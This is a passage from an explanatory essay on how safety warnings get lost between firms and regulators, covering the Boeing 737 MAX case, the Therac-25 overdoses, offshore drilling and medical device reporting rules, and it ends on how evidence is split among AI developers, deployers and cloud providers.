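Prosecutors then charged Forkner individually. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that his messages described a faulty simulator. The judge dismissed two of the six counts before trial. In March 2022, a Texas jury deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him of the other four, all for wire fraud.

Forkner's acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove criminal fraud beyond reasonable doubt. It does not contradict the inspector general's finding that the training officials lacked the information they needed. Boeing's admission that two pilots had deceived the FAA is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it let the company avoid a trial that might have examined its managers and engineers. Forkner was one of those two pilots.

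The case against Boeing reopened in 2024. In January, a panel blew off a MAX in flight, and in May the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal in December, partly because of how the government would choose an independent monitor. In May 2025, prosecutors and Boeing reached a new agreement that required more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending but no guilty plea. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, although he doubted that this was in the public interest. Relatives of the victims asked a federal appeals court to overturn his decision.

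## Accidents seen one hospital at a time: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made it and installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. The accidents were harder to recognise than a plane crash, and for ten months after the first patient was burned, hospitals could not be sure that the machine was responsible. The fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson and the lawyer Clark Turner, draws on court depositions, letters and government memos.

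### How an overdose could look like no dose

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing an electron beam at a target, and this beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. For electron treatment, a turntable moved magnets into place to spread the beam. For X-rays, it moved in the target and a filter that greatly weakened the output. In the turntable's third position, a mirror and a light helped staff aim, and the beam was supposed to stay off. If the turntable was in the wrong position for the beam, a concentrated beam could hit the patient.

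AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent a mismatch. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software, which had at least two dangerous faults.

One software fault could occur when a technician chose X-rays by mistake and then changed the entry to electrons. The screen showed the new choice and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the software could miss a change made during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. When it did, the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

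The other fault was in a counter that the software increased by one on each pass through its setup routine. The software checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the technician pressed "set" at that moment, the beam could come on while the turntable was still in the mirror position.

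The console did not show either kind of overdose. A very intense beam overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading, and the mirror position had no detector. The machine then usually paused, and the technician could resume treatment by pressing the "P" key. Pauses were so common that technicians had stopped worrying about them. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. A technician testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

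### The first three injuries

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman at the Kennestone Regional Oncology Center in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied this was not possible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, called AECL to ask whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not.

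About two weeks after the treatment, Still noticed a matching burn on the woman's back, as if something had gone through her body. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. The hospital had no printed record of the treatment because the machine's printout was off. Its doctors had never seen an overdose of this size, and they had kept sending her back for more treatment on the same machine.

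Still also told colleagues and a professional organisation about the injury. According to *Fatal Dose*, by the journalist Barbara Wade Rose (1994), AECL then called and warned him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. The only evidence for the call is Still's own account.

The patient sued AECL and the hospital that autumn, on 13 November according to Leveson and Turner. The physicist at another hospital, relying on Still, reported that AECL received official notice the same month. AECL's quality assurance manager, however, wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1986 that the company had received the lawsuit that March and had not heard of the injury before, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". Huff (2003), in *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25*, found no evidence that anyone told AECL's engineers or the staff who responded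 to later accidents about the lawsuit.

The second overdose was on 26 July 1985 in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the technician pressed "P" to proceed. The same thing happened repeatedly until the machine shut down. The patient felt a burning sensation, and an AECL technician later estimated her dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The clinic suspected an overdose, took the machine out of service and informed AECL.

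AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. The company told the FDA and the Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau that there was a problem. On 1 August it also wrote to four American hospitals, telling them to check the equipment's position by eye, but did not mention that a patient had been hurt. In September, after modifying the machines, AECL told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. In its final report to the FDA, however, the company admitted that it could "only suspect" the cause.

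The Canadian bureau was not satisfied, and in November 1985 it asked AECL to make the machine shut down completely after a dose-rate fault and to add an independent device for checking the turntable. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had already recommended such a device, and the clinic's lawyer requested it again in January 1986 because the turntable was still causing trouble. AECL did not install one. It kept the option to press "P" but reduced the number of times a technician could do so from five to three.

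The third patient, a woman at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State, developed a striped red mark on her hip after treatment in December 1985. The staff considered whether chemotherapy or the slotted trays that held blocks in the beam had caused the mark, and they X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. On 31 January 1986 they wrote to AECL about a possible overdose.

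AECL's technical support supervisor replied on 24 February that neither the machine nor the technician could have caused the damage. He gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there were apparently "no other instances of similar damage" to any patient. By then AECL had known about the Hamilton injury for almost seven months. The hospital staff recorded the cause as unknown. Their physicist later said they had believed AECL because of its claim about the five orders of magnitude.

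By 20 March 1986, the day before the next accident, knowledge of the three injuries was divided as follows.

| Injury | AECL | US and Canadian regulators | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, June 1985 | Had Still's question and probably the lawsuit | No known report | Did not know |
| Ontario, July 1985 | Knew | Knew | Had heard of a turntable problem; a few in Ontario knew of the injury |
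| Washington, December 1985 | Had the hospital's letter | No known report | Did not know |

### Two accidents in Tyler

On 21 March 1986, a technician at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. When she turned on the beam, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the technician did not know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door. He died five months later.

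The hospital's documents explained Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. Leveson wrote in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on software safety, that AECL had expected to use such messages only during development.

Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, says that when he asked about other overexposures, AECL staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him the company knew of none. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent engineering firm found no sign of one, and the hospital started using the machine again on 7 April.

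Four days later, the same technician made the same correction while treating another man, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. The man died within three weeks. The technician remembered exactly what she had typed, and she and Hager stayed at the console that Friday evening, entering the prescription over and over until the malfunction message reappeared. They found that the fault occurred only if she edited the prescription as quickly as an experienced technician would. After practice, Hager could produce it whenever he wanted.

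An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the error. Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine. The company measured the dose at 25,000 rads.

Hager's persistence mattered, but it also mattered that both accidents happened at his hospital, because he could compare them without needing information from anyone else. They were only three weeks apart and involved the same technician, the same correction and the same message. No other hospital had yet had two overdoses.

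A radiation therapy school in Chicago also had evidence of the same fault, in its older Therac-20. The machine's fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped up to three times a week when new students arrived, and then the failures stopped for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, the school's physicist, found that certain ways of editing a prescription caused the failures, and that the Therac-20 had the same software error. Its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error had only been a nuisance. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know until then that the two machines shared some software, which is a case of structural secrecy within the company.

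### Hospitals and regulators compare the accidents

On 15 April AECL reported the Tyler accidents to the FDA and wrote to the hospitals, telling them to remove the cursor-up key and tape over its switch. The FDA had already heard about the accidents from the Texas health department. On 2 May it declared the machine defective, demanded a plan to correct it and told AECL to write to the hospitals again, because the first letter described neither the defect nor the danger.

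The hospitals' physicists formed a users' group, which first met at a conference in Seattle in August 1986. According to the meeting notes, everyone complained about the lack of information. AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours and had no policy to "keep things quiet". The physicists also exchanged safety ideas. A clinic in Vancouver had added a protective circuit that AECL considered redundant, and a Toronto hospital had decided to fit a monitor that could stop an excessive dose in a fraction of a second. The group started a newsletter, in which Still listed eight problems he had found and asked whether the machine relied too much on software.

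The FDA questioned AECL about its testing and learned that the company had no single test plan for the software. One reviewer asked whether AECL should have known about the problem before the Tyler accidents, given the Georgia lawsuit. Hospitals were still using the machines. Gordon Symonds, a physicist at the Canadian bureau, told Rose that a ban would have meant telling patients they could not have their treatment.

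On 17 January 1987, a man at the Yakima hospital received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. His burn had the same stripes as the woman's a year earlier. The hospital re-examined her case and concluded that she had also received an overdose. AECL traced the new accident to the counter, and an FDA official thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose. The man, who also had terminal cancer, died in April. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the accident, but the company had not yet installed them.

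In February the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. In March the company, the hospitals and the regulators met in Toronto, and each physicist described the accidents at his own hospital. Some had brought lawyers. This was probably the first time everyone involved had gone through all six accidents together, 21 months after the first patient was injured. According to Symonds, they agreed within a day on what to do. AECL's final changes included the independent turntable check that the Canadian bureau had requested in 1985, and nobody reported another accident with the refitted machines.

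### Who had a duty to report

American law put the duty to report on manufacturers. *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a report by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a rule that took effect in December 1984. Manufacturers and importers had to tell the FDA when they learned of information that reasonably suggested a device might have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They also had to report a malfunction likely to do so if it happened again. A separate rule on radiation accidents, which CustomsMobile's *Manufacturers' Reports on Accidental Radiation Occurrences* dates to 1973, also applied to manufacturers. Its present wording, according to FindLaw, requires an immediate report once there are reasonable grounds to suspect an accident.

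Hospitals did not have to report device problems to the FDA or the maker until Congress changed the law in 1990. According to *FDA*, a page on the teaching site ComputingCases.org, they had been exempt because a maker was expected to hear about problems first and know enough about the device to help solve them.

Evidence against the first assumption already existed. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) surveyed a national sample of hospitals about problems with ten kinds of device in 1984, before the 1984 rule took effect. Hospitals had reported only about half of the problems to anyone outside, and less than half of those in which a patient was injured. Most of these reports were oral. The FDA never learned of 99% of the problems. GAO expected the new rule to help only slightly, because makers could not report what hospitals had not told them.

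The Therac-25 exposed a different weakness, since all the hospitals contacted AECL. AECL informed the FDA about Hamilton, but the FDA apparently did not learn about the Georgia injury until after the Tyler accidents. AECL had to report an injury only if the evidence reasonably suggested that the machine was at fault, and in practice AECL made that judgement. A company convinced that its machine could not overdose anyone would see little to report. The FDA therefore relied on AECL's view of the machine, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's view of MCAS. Other device makers were no more reliable, and GAO (1989) later told Congress that only about a quarter of those the FDA expected to report did so in any year.

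### Structural secrecy or concealment

Of AECL's failures, structural secrecy best explains the one involving the Georgia lawsuit. Administrators must have known about the suit by November 1985, but the people answering hospitals' questions may not have, and FDA investigators found that AECL had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents. Inattention also played a part. Still had asked almost exactly the right question in June, and nobody at AECL seems to have found out why he asked it.

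The reply to Yakima is harder to judge. AECL had modified all its machines because of Hamilton, so the support supervisor very likely knew about that accident. He may have believed it was irrelevant, since AECL blamed it on a switch problem that it thought it had fixed. Rose suggests that "similar damage" may have referred only to the stripes. If so, the statement was a serious misjudgement but not a lie, though it still left the hospital with a false impression.

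The denial in Tyler looks more like concealment. A quality assurance manager would almost certainly have known about an injury that had led to a recall, and AECL itself said it learned of the lawsuit at around this time. If Hager's recollection is right, the manager gave a false answer to a direct question about patient safety. Structure does not explain AECL's letters either. The company knew in August 1985 that a patient had been hurt, and in April 1986 it knew why the cursor key was dangerous, but it left both facts out of its letters to the people who most needed to know them.

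AECL told both regulators about Hamilton, so it was not trying to hide every accident. The surviving evidence reveals little about what individual employees knew or intended. Leveson and Turner acknowledge that they had no detailed information about AECL's management or quality control and had to infer most of it from letters and similar sources. They could not guarantee that the documents were correct, and many are not public. The FDA investigated the machine's defects, but there was no formal accident inquiry like the one after Challenger, and the lawsuits ended in settlements. Leveson had also been an expert witness in two of them. AECL told Rose that the article was inaccurate in places and did not credit the company for its fast response, but it refused to say which parts were wrong.

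Leveson and Turner warn manufacturers against trying to keep agencies and users "in the dark". On the evidence they present, this is a fair description of the letters and probably of the denial in Tyler, but it is too strong for the lawsuit.

### Why reports should meet at the maker

A single hospital had little chance of recognising the pattern. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, so the staff there had good reason to trust it. One unexplained burn could be attributed to an allergic reaction, an electric shock or a heating pad, but three in seven months, on only eleven machines, would have been much harder to dismiss.

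AECL was the only organisation in contact with every hospital. It also had the design, the source code and engineers who visited the machines. It could have warned all the hospitals with a single letter. A regulator could have collected the same reports, but would have needed AECL's help to interpret them.

Combining the first three reports would have shown that patients were being burned in ways AECL considered impossible. That was enough reason to warn hospitals, stop technicians from resuming treatment after a dose fault and install the independent check Canada wanted on the turntable's position. The check would probably have prevented the last overdose, which happened with the turntable in the wrong position. The combined reports would probably not have revealed the fault behind the Tyler accidents, which was in a different part of the software.

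When a maker fails in this role, the hospitals are worse off than if they had only lacked news from one another. Yakima's staff took AECL's assurance as evidence that their patient's burn had some other cause, which would have been reasonable if AECL had investigated the other reports properly. It had not, so its assurance had little value, like that of the firms that reported "no concern" in the earlier example.

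Like AECL, the manufacturer of a home monitor for infants' breathing had information in its files that regulators lacked. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1990), a study of underreporting, found that the company had recorded 82 complaints in six years, including 70 in which the device was returned because a patient had died.

Regulators and users can act as a backup, but neither did so early enough here. The FDA and the Canadian bureau both knew about the Hamilton accident, but in early 1986 the Yakima physicists did not know that a patient had been hurt there. The users' group worked much better once it formed, partly because it was so small. The physicists responsible for eleven machines could telephone one another and meet in one room, which users of a product sold in the thousands could hardly do.

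## What later reporting rules changed offshore, in aviation and in medicine

Most industries are too large for everyone involved to talk directly, so they need rules about who must tell whom. The United States wrote several such rules after the Therac-25, Macondo and 737 MAX accidents. These rules worked best when they required someone to report a specific fact, and less well when a company or hospital first had to decide that the fact mattered.

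### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service both collected money from oil companies and policed their safety. The Department of the Interior broke it up in 2010 and 2011 and moved safety regulation to a new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). This removed a conflict of interest, but BSEE still depended on operators for facts about their wells, so the new rules probably mattered more than the reorganization.

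The broadest rule requires every offshore operator to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), a documented programme for finding and controlling hazards. According to BSEE, the October 2010 rule turned a practice already recommended by the American Petroleum Institute into a requirement. The previous regulator had raised the idea in 2006 and scheduled a September 2009 public meeting on a draft, seven months before the Macondo blowout.

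eCFR's *30 CFR Part 250 Subpart S* requires the programme to include hazard analysis, management of change, incident investigation and audits. It also requires "stop work authority", which lets anyone on a rig halt work that looks dangerous. That might have helped the uneasy mudlogger at Macondo, but not the men who misread the pressure test, because they saw no danger.

The rule puts responsibility for contractors on the operator. Its stated aim is to hold the operator accountable for the facility's overall safety, which includes making sure that contractors and subcontractors have safety policies that support the operator's own (Federal Register, 2010). The two sides must agree on safety practices before work starts, but the contractor does not need a SEMS programme. Under such a rule, BP could hardly have argued that it was Halliburton's job to point out problems with the cement. But the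 rule does not specifically oblige a contractor to pass on the result of a failed laboratory test. Operators must also circulate their investigation findings, but only within their own organisation. Transocean's North Sea near miss happened in British waters on another company's well, so this duty would not have brought the lesson to the Deepwater Horizon.

A separate rule of October 2010 dealt with the negative pressure test. On wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed, operators must run the test and send the regulator the procedure and pass criteria in advance. They need approval to change either, and they must report a confirmed failure. At Macondo, this would have required BP to settle the procedure before the last morning and to tell the agency when it moved the test. The rule is narrow, but it sets specific requirements where SEMS has only general ones.

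Blowouts are too rare to show whether SEMS prevents them. BSEE has analysed four rounds of audits, but it is easier for an auditor to check that an operator has an agreement with its contractor than to find out whether a worried engineer would use it.

BSEE also wanted companies to pool their experience. In 2013 it agreed with the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal statistical agency, to set up SafeOCS, a confidential system for reporting near misses. The system now has three parts (Veazey, 2018). Companies must report failures of well control equipment during drilling and other well work, and of safety equipment on producing wells. Reporting other near misses is voluntary. Reports go to the statistical agency, which is not allowed to give BSEE an identifiable report to use against the company that sent it.

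In July 2018, BSEE (2018) announced that participation had risen from 3% to 59%, which does not mean that companies reported 59% of events. Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing* reports that 14 of 20 active rig operators logged 821 equipment failures in six months of 2016. The other six may have had no failures or may not have reported them, so their silence is as ambiguous as "no concern" was in the example of the three firms.

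The voluntary part began with a pilot that drew interest from only nine companies, including two drilling companies and one service company. They kept their records in different forms, and the petroleum industry journal JPT describes how hard it was to combine them without asking each firm to reformat its data. Pooling has since produced some useful results, such as a SafeOCS study, published in January 2026, of how well offshore safety valves perform. A single operator might have too few failures to answer that question. However, Halliburton's foam tests would not have triggered either compulsory report, because a bad laboratory result is not an equipment failure.

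### Aircraft certification and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and its disclosure rules come close to describing MCAS. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that operates safety-critical controls without a command from the pilots, including how the system can fail. It must also disclose any condition it expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results. The duty starts with the application for certification and continues as the design changes. It would have covered the stronger version of MCAS and the ten-second simulator result.

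The Act also changed how the FAA delegates work. The agency must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's delegated unit and assign advisers to those who make safety findings, which gives them a contact outside the company. Before it delegates certain findings about new or critical features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act forbids managers to interfere with the unit's members and legally protects manufacturers' employees who report safety violations.

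The evidence on these changes is mixed. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the Act found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against its representatives, but that their pay and layoff ranking were still vulnerable to it. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX after the representative found that it did not meet the standards. The allegation suggests that the pressure had not stopped. The FAA found out in this case, but we can't tell from one case how often such pressure went undetected.

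The disclosure rules mostly concern design, but Boeing's next serious failure was in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The panel, known as a door plug, filled an opening in the fuselage for an optional exit. The four bolts that should have stopped it from sliding upward were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

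The supplier Spirit AeroSystems had made and installed the plug. According to FlightGlobal, the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, on 31 August 2023, someone at Boeing recorded five damaged rivets beside the plug the next day, and Spirit staff at the factory finished replacing them on 19 September. They could not replace the rivets until someone opened the plug, which meant removing the bolts. It was unclear for some time who had removed them, and Fortune (2024) noted that the preliminary accident report did not include this information.

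*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, established that Boeing's staff had opened the plug. Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed a part that had already passed inspection. The record would have listed the work needed to restore the plug and triggered a new inspection. Nobody created one, so nobody inspected the plug after it was closed. No one with experience of opening or closing these plugs was on duty at the time, and none of the staff said they knew who had opened it. The airline could not have spotted the problem in a routine preflight check.

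The warning therefore never existed in a form that anyone could pass on. The record mattered more because the work was divided, with Spirit's crew repairing the rivets and Boeing handling the plug. But Boeing already had a rule for this situation and its staff did not follow it, so inattention explains the accident better than structural secrecy does. The inattention was mostly management's, since the NTSB found the instruction on removing parts unclear and hard to use, and Boeing's training on it inadequate. Boeing's safety management system, a voluntary counterpart to SEMS, was still under development and did not identify the risk. A 2024 FAA rule requires aircraft manufacturers to have such systems.

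Structural secrecy was more evident inside the FAA. Boeing's trouble complying with the instruction had been documented for at least ten years, and the FAA had accepted a series of corrections that did not work. The FAA's audit planning and record systems could not identify recurring violations. The agency had many separate pieces of evidence but no good way to combine them, so a stronger duty on Boeing to disclose would not have solved this part of the problem.

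The NTSB made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing. They include stronger surveillance of manufacturing and better tracking of removed parts, according to Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Boeing and Spirit were designing a backup to hold the plug in place without its bolts, and that the FAA was unlikely to certify it before 2026. The backup may be the most reliable remedy, because it would work even if the paperwork failed again.

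The FAA relied less on Boeing's records. It limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month in January 2024 and put more inspectors in the factories. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. Boeing bought much of Spirit in December 2025. Common ownership may simplify repairs like this one, although the missing record was Boeing's own.

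### Medical devices

Medicine started further behind, because hospitals in the 1980s had no duty to report device problems. *Medical Devices*, GAO's survey of problems in 1984, suggests why the FDA received so few reports. Slightly more than half of the health professionals surveyed did not know that the agency had a reporting system. Hospitals were more likely to tell someone outside if the device was under warranty or a service contract, much as the Norwegian contractor heard about faulty equipment only when a guarantee was involved. The manufacturer would then often repair or replace the device, which solved the hospital's problem but left others unaware of it.

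The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended the reporting duty to hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities. These facilities must report once they have reasonable grounds to suspect the device, as manufacturers had to under the 1984 rule. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) sets out the main duties as they stood in 1996.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
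| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer; FDA only if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Summary of its reports | FDA | Twice a year |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs urgent corrective action | FDA | 5 working days |

The Act kept the manufacturer central to reporting. If it had applied in 1985, the hospital in Georgia would have had to report its patient's burn to AECL, which it had effectively done anyway. But the FDA should also have learned of the burn from the hospital's summary by January 1986. It already knew about the overdose in Ontario, so it could have connected the two cases before the accidents in Tyler, provided the hospital filed its summary and somebody at the FDA compared it with the Canadian case.

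Hospitals often did not file reports. Congress's budget office had expected about 40,000 extra reports a year, but between 1992 and 1995 the FDA received about 3,200 a year from hospitals and other facilities. About a third of the facilities that sent individual reports did not send the matching summaries. Manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths over those four years and facilities reported 978. The gap somewhat overstates the facilities' underreporting, because manufacturers had to forward reports even when they believed their device was not responsible. Still, the FDA concluded from a comparison of 1993 reports that there was "obviously gross underreporting or misunderstanding".

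Some of this was the FDA's fault. It published the final regulation four years late, in December 1995. In a 1993 survey of 468 facilities in three states, only 46% knew about the requirements. Manufacturers' reports did increase, from about 19,000 a year in the four years before the Act to more than 70,000 in the next four. But silicone breast implants accounted for nearly a third of those the FDA received between 1992 and 1994.

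Infections spread by duodenoscopes tested the same rules two decades later. A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth into the small intestine, often to treat blocked bile ducts. Staff reuse it, and bacteria could survive cleaning in the mechanism at its tip. Most of the outbreaks involved Olympus scopes. In January 2016, a report by a Senate committee's minority staff linked scopes with a sealed channel to at least 25 outbreaks of resistant infections, which had affected at least 250 patients worldwide since 2012. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016) suggested that these counts were too low.

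At least 16 American hospitals had patients with infections linked to tainted medical scopes, and none of the hospitals appeared to have filed the required reports properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals failed to report outbreaks linked to tainted scopes, Senate report says* (2016). The FDA did not warn hospitals until 19 February 2015, after the newspaper had described an outbreak at a Los Angeles hospital. By then, at least 195 patients across the country had been infected.

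Each hospital could see its own outbreak, and staff could blame poor cleaning or the patients' existing illnesses, just as a burn from the Therac-25 could look like a reaction to something else. The duty to report begins only when someone suspects the device, so it does little when no one does. Ignorance of the rules and fear of liability probably also kept hospitals from reporting. Structural secrecy is a weaker excuse for the FDA and Olympus. The FDA had been investigating since the autumn of 2013, and Olympus knew about infections in Europe. In 2018 Olympus's Japanese subsidiary pleaded guilty to distributing the scopes after failing to file required reports on them, and paid $85 million in fines and forfeiture.

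Manufacturers still send many reports late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a 2025 analysis of 4.4 million reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. Only 71% arrived within 30 days. Another 9% were at least 180 days old, and about 15% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that enforcement against a few companies could greatly reduce late reporting. Hospitals still submit only about 0.5% of the reports in the FDA's device database, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*.

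### What makes people report

Many health workers who see a problem with a medical device never report one. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, published in 2026, combined surveys of health professionals. About 45% had encountered harm or a problem involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys, so these averages are rough. The usual barriers include fear of blame and doubts about whether reporting achieves anything, according to *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*.

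In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and others report such events to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, remove names before sharing a report. The FAA normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

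The neutral body matters because people are reluctant to confess to an agency that can punish them. SafeOCS copied this feature by sending reports to statisticians. As a result, BSEE cannot use an identifiable report to follow up a worrying event on a particular rig. A confidential system is therefore better at finding patterns than at stopping an immediate danger, because to stop one a regulator needs to know which machine or well is involved. But a report can leave out the reporter's name and still include the machine's model, which would have been enough to link the Therac-25 burns.

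Legal protection also works only if staff trust it. The 1990 Act generally kept hospitals' reports out of private lawsuits, yet FDA officials and medical representatives told GAO that fear of liability still deterred staff from reporting, particularly when a user's error might be to blame. Many staff did not know the reporting rules, let alone the protection. Manufacturers and hospitals also said they did not know what the FDA did with their reports. The FDA did not routinely tell hospitals what it had learned, so staff had little reason to think reporting was worthwhile.

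### Noise and unread reports

Someone also has to read the reports. Malfunction reports were the most likely to reveal a fault before it hurt anyone, but the FDA built up a backlog of about 48,900 of them between March 1994 and April 1995 because it gave priority to reports of deaths and serious injuries. It screened the malfunction reports for urgent hazards, though many did not enter its database until 1996.

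At least 57% of the reports from hospitals and other facilities between 1992 and 1995 were ones the Act did not require, and thousands lacked basic facts such as what had happened to the patient. A firm or hospital that is unsure of its duty has good reason to report defensively, since an extra form takes little effort and a missing one may bring a penalty. These extra reports add to the regulator's work. In 1996 the FDA used about 80 full-time positions for a system that had received roughly 100,000 reports the year before. Manufacturers alone later sent about 1.3 million a year, which would take more than 1,000 people at the same ratio.

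The FDA has tried to reduce the work by asking for less detail. Its final regulation let it exempt companies from parts of the reporting rules, and for years it allowed some manufacturers to submit quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. It announced the end of that programme in 2019, but *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports a BMJ study which found that summary reporting had continued under exemptions the FDA never made public. In 11% of the summary reports, the manufacturer had wrongly entered the number of events as one, which left nearly 12,000 events hidden. More than half identified no problem with the device or its use. Doctors who searched the public database could not have known that its counts were too low. The FDA had created this gap itself, partly to cope with the volume of reports.

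In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system to replace seven databases that together handled about 6 million reports a year on drugs, devices and other products. It planned to move device reports there by the end of May and to publish them in real time instead of quarterly. This should make related reports easier to find, but it won't add information that was never entered. In openFDA's device data for May to September 2026, more than 67,000 entries carried the label "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem".

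GAO had suggested another approach in 1986, getting good reports from a representative sample of hospitals instead of poor ones from all of them. This could work well for common equipment such as infusion pumps, but it would be a poor way to catch problems with a machine like the Therac-25, which only five American hospitals had. If the FDA had chosen 5% of hospitals at random, the chance of including at least two of those five would have been about 2%.

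## What AI developers, deployers and cloud providers can each see

AECL built and serviced the Therac-25, so every hospital that used the machine knew whom to call. An AI product often combines the work of several companies. A developer trains the model, a deployer uses it in its own work or product, and a cloud provider owns the computers that run the model or the software around it. The cloud provider may also sell access to other firms' models.

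Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that manages appointments. The software firm that built the assistant uses another company's model through a cloud provider. A patient asks for a later physiotherapy session, and the assistant cancels all her appointments that month, including a scan.

Several companies handle her request. The software firm's program combines her message with a list of her appointments and the firm's standing instructions to the model. Together these make up the prompt. The cloud provider's computers run the model, and its output is a request to use a tool, in this case the cancel function of the hospital's booking system. The firm's program carries out the request and usually includes the result in the next prompt. The evidence about the mistake would typically be divided like this:

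| Evidence | Hospital | Software firm | Cloud provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model | Published results | Published results and its own tests of the assistant | Published results, perhaps its own tests | Full results of its own tests |
| Instructions to the model | Rarely sees them | Wrote them | Only if it keeps prompts | Only if it receives prompts |
| Prompts and outputs | Only what the assistant displays | Yes, if it keeps logs | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |
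| Tool logs | The booking system's record | Yes, if it keeps logs | Only what appears in prompts and outputs | Only what appears in prompts and outputs |
| Customer identity | Knows the patient | Knows the hospital | Knows the software firm | May know the software firm |
| Harm | Yes, once someone notices | If the hospital complains | Rarely | Rarely |

The developer may have found in testing that the model sometimes clears a whole calendar when someone asks to move one entry, but it probably doesn't know that anyone uses the model to schedule scans. The hospital knows that a patient missed her scan, but may not know which model the assistant uses. The software firm deals with both, so it is best placed to connect the two facts, but it can do so only if the hospital complains and the developer discloses the weakness.

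### Studies of AI supply chains

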